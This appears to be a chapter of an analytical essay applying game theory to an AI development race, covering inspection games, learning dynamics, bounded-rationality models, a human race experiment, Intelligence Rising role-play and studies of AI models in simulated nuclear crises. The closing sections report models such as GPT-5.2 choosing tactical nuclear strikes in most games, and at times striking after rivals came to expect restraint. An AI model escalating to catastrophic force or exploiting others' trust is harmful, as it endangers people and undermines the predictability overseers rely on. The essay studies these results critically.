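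In the only equilibrium, each side is indifferent between its options. If the monitor inspects with probability i, the developer's expected payoff from cheating is 2(1 − i) − 8i, which equals 0 when i is 20%. If the developer cheats with probability c, the monitor's expected loss from not inspecting is 10c, which equals its loss from inspecting when c is 10%. The monitor therefore inspects 20% of the time and the developer cheats 10% of the time.

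A heavier penalty does not reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If the developer lost 18 instead of 8 when caught, the monitor would inspect only 10% of the time and the developer would still cheat 10% of the time. Halving the cost of inspections would reduce cheating to 5%.

This equilibrium would provide little safety during an abrupt transition. Cheating goes undetected in 8% of months, so the monitor has a 57% chance of missing at least one breach over ten months. The equilibrium is also sensitive to small errors. If the monitor inspected 19% of the time instead of 20%, the developer's best reply would be to cheat every month.

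A monitor that could bind itself in advance would do better. If a treaty fixed the inspection rate at 21%, the developer would expect to lose slightly by cheating, so it would always comply. The monitor would lose 0.21 a month on average, compared with 1 in the equilibrium. But the treaty would have to hold the monitor to its promise, because once the developer was complying, the monitor would be tempted to stop inspecting.

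### Why players might never get there

Now suppose that each side simply chooses its best reply to what the other did last month. They start with a compliant developer and no inspections:

| Month | Developer | Monitor | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Does not inspect | 0, 0 |
| 2 | Cheats | Does not inspect | 2, −10 |
| 3 | Cheats | Inspects | −8, −1 |
| 4 | Complies | Inspects | 0, −1 |

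Month 5 is the same as month 1, so the cycle repeats forever. The developer cheats half the time and averages −1.5 a month, while the monitor averages −3. Both do worse than they would in equilibrium, where they average 0 and −1, even though each responds sensibly to what it last saw.

More sophisticated ways of adjusting can fail too. In "Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" (2003), the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied players who know their own payoffs and see what others do, but do not know the others' payoffs. Rival laboratories are in roughly this position, since none knows how much the others value winning. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth rule for adjusting to current play leads such players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. They later showed that rules with memory and random experimentation can succeed, but these may take a long search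 by trial and error.

Players who know everyone's payoffs could try to calculate an equilibrium instead. This is easy in a game with two players and two options each. But in "The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium" (2009), the computer scientists Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that the general problem is as hard as any in a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the game, and five players with ten yes-or-no decisions each can produce about a million billion. The proof concerns the worst case, so a particular large game may still be easy to solve. AI might help with the calculation, but it would still need to know what each player wants.

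Players may not converge on an equilibrium even with full knowledge. Jason Milionis, Papadimitriou and two colleagues showed in "An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics" (2023) that in some games, no rule for moving from one set of strategies to the next reaches a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Their examples for exact equilibria are unusual games that depend on exact ties between payoffs, but for close approximations to an equilibrium, the failure extends to a range of games that does not depend on such ties.

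None of these proofs shows that an AI race would fail to reach an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side reaches it as soon as it notices that racing is better whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, if both players begin by holding back, neither has a reason to start racing. Convergence is least certain in games like the inspection game, where one side wants to match the other's conduct and the other wants to avoid a match.

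### What learning can achieve

Learning can more reliably lead to a correlated equilibrium, an idea the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each player receives a recommendation that depends on a shared signal, and no player gains by disobeying it if the others follow theirs. At a traffic light, for example, drivers who see red stop because they expect the cross traffic to go.

A shared signal could settle the earlier game of chicken over whose rules will govern superintelligence. Suppose a public coin toss decides which state stands firm. The loser gets 1 by giving way and −10 by also standing firm, so it gives way. The winner gets 4 by standing firm and only 2 by also giving way, so it stands firm. Before the toss, each state can expect 2.5, more than the 2 it would get if both gave way.

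In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell described a simple way to learn such behaviour. A player calculates how much better it would have done over the whole history if it had chosen another option every time it chose its current one. It then switches to the better option with a probability that rises with this regret. If everyone does this, the long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In the inspection game, the inspector would inspect about 20% of the time on average, and the other player would cheat about 10% of the time. The procedure doesn't favour good outcomes, and in a prisoner's dilemma it leads both players to race.

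Learning an equilibrium also takes time. With standard learning methods, the guaranteed margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. Players who decided once a month would need more than eight years to play 100 rounds, and a six-month transition would give them six rounds. The payoffs would also change as AI improved, so what players learned in January might be wrong by April, and they couldn't learn from a catastrophe that ended the game.

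Practice exercises might teach rivals beforehand which signals to trust and what each side would regard as a breach, but nobody's survival would be at stake in an exercise.

### Players who think only a few steps ahead

If players have no time to learn, the outcome depends on how they reason the first time. Level-k theory assumes that people think a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on.

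In "Unraveling in Guessing Games" (1995), Rosemarie Nagel asked people to pick a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. In the first round the average was about 37, and many choices fitted one or two steps of reasoning from a starting point of 50.

Shallow reasoning could slow a race. In the earlier preemption example, two firms would both like to adopt a technology in December, but fear of coming second makes June the equilibrium date. If a level-0 firm plans for December, a level-1 firm moves in November and a level-2 firm in October. Reaching June takes six steps of reasoning.

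In a stag hunt, players' assumptions about how a thoughtless, level-0 rival behaves can determine what every higher level does. In the LessWrong game with a 15% chance of catastrophe, a player should pause only if it is more than 63% sure that its rival will too. If players assume that a level-0 rival would toss a coin, level 1 races, and so does every level above it. If they assume that it would follow an existing agreement to pause, every level pauses. A well-known norm could therefore prevent a race even if nobody could enforce it, as long as people expected others to follow it without much thought.

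### Players who make mistakes

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed another model of imperfect play in "Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games" (1995). Players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In a common version,

probability of racing = 1 / (1 + e^(−λA))

Here A is the average payoff from racing minus the average payoff from pausing, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to A. A player chooses at random when λ is 0 and almost never makes a mistake when λ is very large. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player also correctly anticipates how often the other will make mistakes.

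In the LessWrong game with a 15% chance of catastrophe, racing against a rival who is certain to pause lowers a player's payoff by 0.5. With λ at 5, the player still races by mistake 7.6% of the time. The rival anticipates this, has less to lose by racing, and races 12% of the time. The first player responds by racing 16% of the time, and the process continues until both race about 98% of the time. With λ at 10, the player initially races by mistake only 0.7% of the time, and both keep pausing more than 99% of the time.

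Mutual pausing is a Nash equilibrium in both cases, but it persists only when errors are smaller. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, it would also persist with λ at 5, because a player would lose twice as much by racing against a pauser and mistakes would be rarer. Officials deciding in a hurry with poor information probably make more errors (a lower λ) than they would in calmer times, so a fast transition could eliminate an equilibrium even if nobody's goals changed.

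### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

In every round, both participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The winner received a bonus of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of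 10%, 60% or 90%.

Suppose players could only be safe in every round or unsafe in every round, and the race lasted the expected nine rounds. If r is the maximum risk, the average payoffs are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − r) | 68 × (1 − r) |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium if r is at least 0.515, since its payoff of 59 is then at least as much as a player could get by being unsafe. Mutual unsafety is an equilibrium if r is at most 0.921. Between these cutoffs the game has both equilibria, like a stag hunt.

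These cutoffs no longer apply once players can respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With these added, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can make one unsafe move and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move has a setback risk of under 7% and raises the rival's average payoff from 59 to about 103.

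With all four strategies available, the equilibria imply constant unsafe development at the two lower risk levels and constant safe development at the highest. The participants did neither:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices observed after round one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 0% | 56% |

Players apparently did not find these equilibria in a race of about nine rounds, although they knew the rules and had passed a comprehension test. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a model in which strategies spread if they earn more. It fit best with weak pressure towards the more profitable strategies and a lot of random variation.

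Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants behaved almost identically at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, differing by less than 0.03 standard deviations. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict unsafe choices either. People were more reckless when the maximum risk was 10%, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that condition after seeing the earlier results.

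The strongest pattern, found in exploratory analysis, was that participants had roughly double the odds of choosing unsafe development if a rival had done so in the previous round. In a model of the kind planned in advance, the increase was only about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just been safe, players one step behind had about a third higher odds of making an unsafe choice in one version of the analysis, but the difference was not significant in another. When a player had just been unsafe and its rival safe, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to choose unsafely. These results are associations, so they don't prove that a rival's move or a player's position caused the next choice.

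In the experiment, only a winner could suffer a setback, so a participant could stay safe by coming second. In a race to superintelligence, an AI catastrophe would hit the loser too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that they ignore a shared danger.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Groups have also role-played the whole transition in Intelligence Rising, a strategy exercise in which teams play governments and technology companies, usually those of the United States and China. In each turn, the teams secretly choose policies and research projects, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

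No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. In at least 25 of the games, most players were working in or training for AI development or governance. Many understood the danger and argued for safety while playing companies, then cut corners near the end.

Races often led to talks in the final turns, but under time pressure the two governments usually failed to reach a satisfactory deal. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Cyberattacks and theft could also overturn a lead in the last turn. Several teams often completed the technology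 at the same time.

Pausing development before AI reached the most advanced level often prevented disaster in the games. Players had the best prospects when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on thorough verification. This fits the idea that players need practice with each other before they can coordinate. But even the best-prepared teams usually had to roll dice to learn whether their AI was safe.

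The exercise is better at showing how an agreement can fail than how often one would. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They designed the game so that progress was fast and companies raced ahead unless governments acted. The rules set victory conditions, and players knew the game was about to end, so they had less to lose by betraying each other. In Friedman and Oprea's experiment, cooperation also collapsed in the last seconds. Real leaders would expect to live with the consequences of breaking an agreement, unless they thought a decisive advantage would protect them.

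### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

AI models can play through many more simulated crises than people can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

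Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military targets, in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Its opponents had come to expect restraint, and some misjudged it just before it struck. A player who knows that a race is ending has less reason to protect its reputation, so a rival's past caution may be a poor guide to its final moves.

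The games also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Accidents were most dangerous when players were already close to disaster. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and two of those times an accident had escalated a move that was already extreme.

The effect of the deadlines is uncertain because Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The crises with deadlines also had different stories from those without, including threats to a regime's survival and fears of a first strike. There were few games, and some prompts encouraged boldness with warnings that an opportunity might not come again.

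### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of simpler questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the danger was described. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

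In the crisis scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. They chose one of the two nuclear options 8% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and all models recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain why nuclear use was so much more common in Payne's games. Repetition may explain some of it. A 2% chance of nuclear use per decision becomes a 26% chance of at least one use over 15 decisions. A game with a winner and an opponent that fights back also creates pressures that a single question does not. A model that looks cautious in a one-question test may therefore behave differently in a long crisis.

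The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. In an equilibrium like the one in the inspection game, players randomise at exact rates that leave the rival with nothing to gain by changing strategy. Nothing in these results suggests that the models' variation serves this purpose. A government that asked for advice once could get a different recommendation than if it had asked a minute later, which would make its conduct harder for a rival to predict.

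The models' recommendations also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not treat this gap as proof of bias, because some of it may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

Neither study compared the models with people facing the same decisions, so both are weak evidence about how presidents or company heads would behave. They are more relevant to governments that use AI for advice, though newer models may answer differently. The multiple-choice format also left out some answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, but the original options were only to cooperate or refuse.
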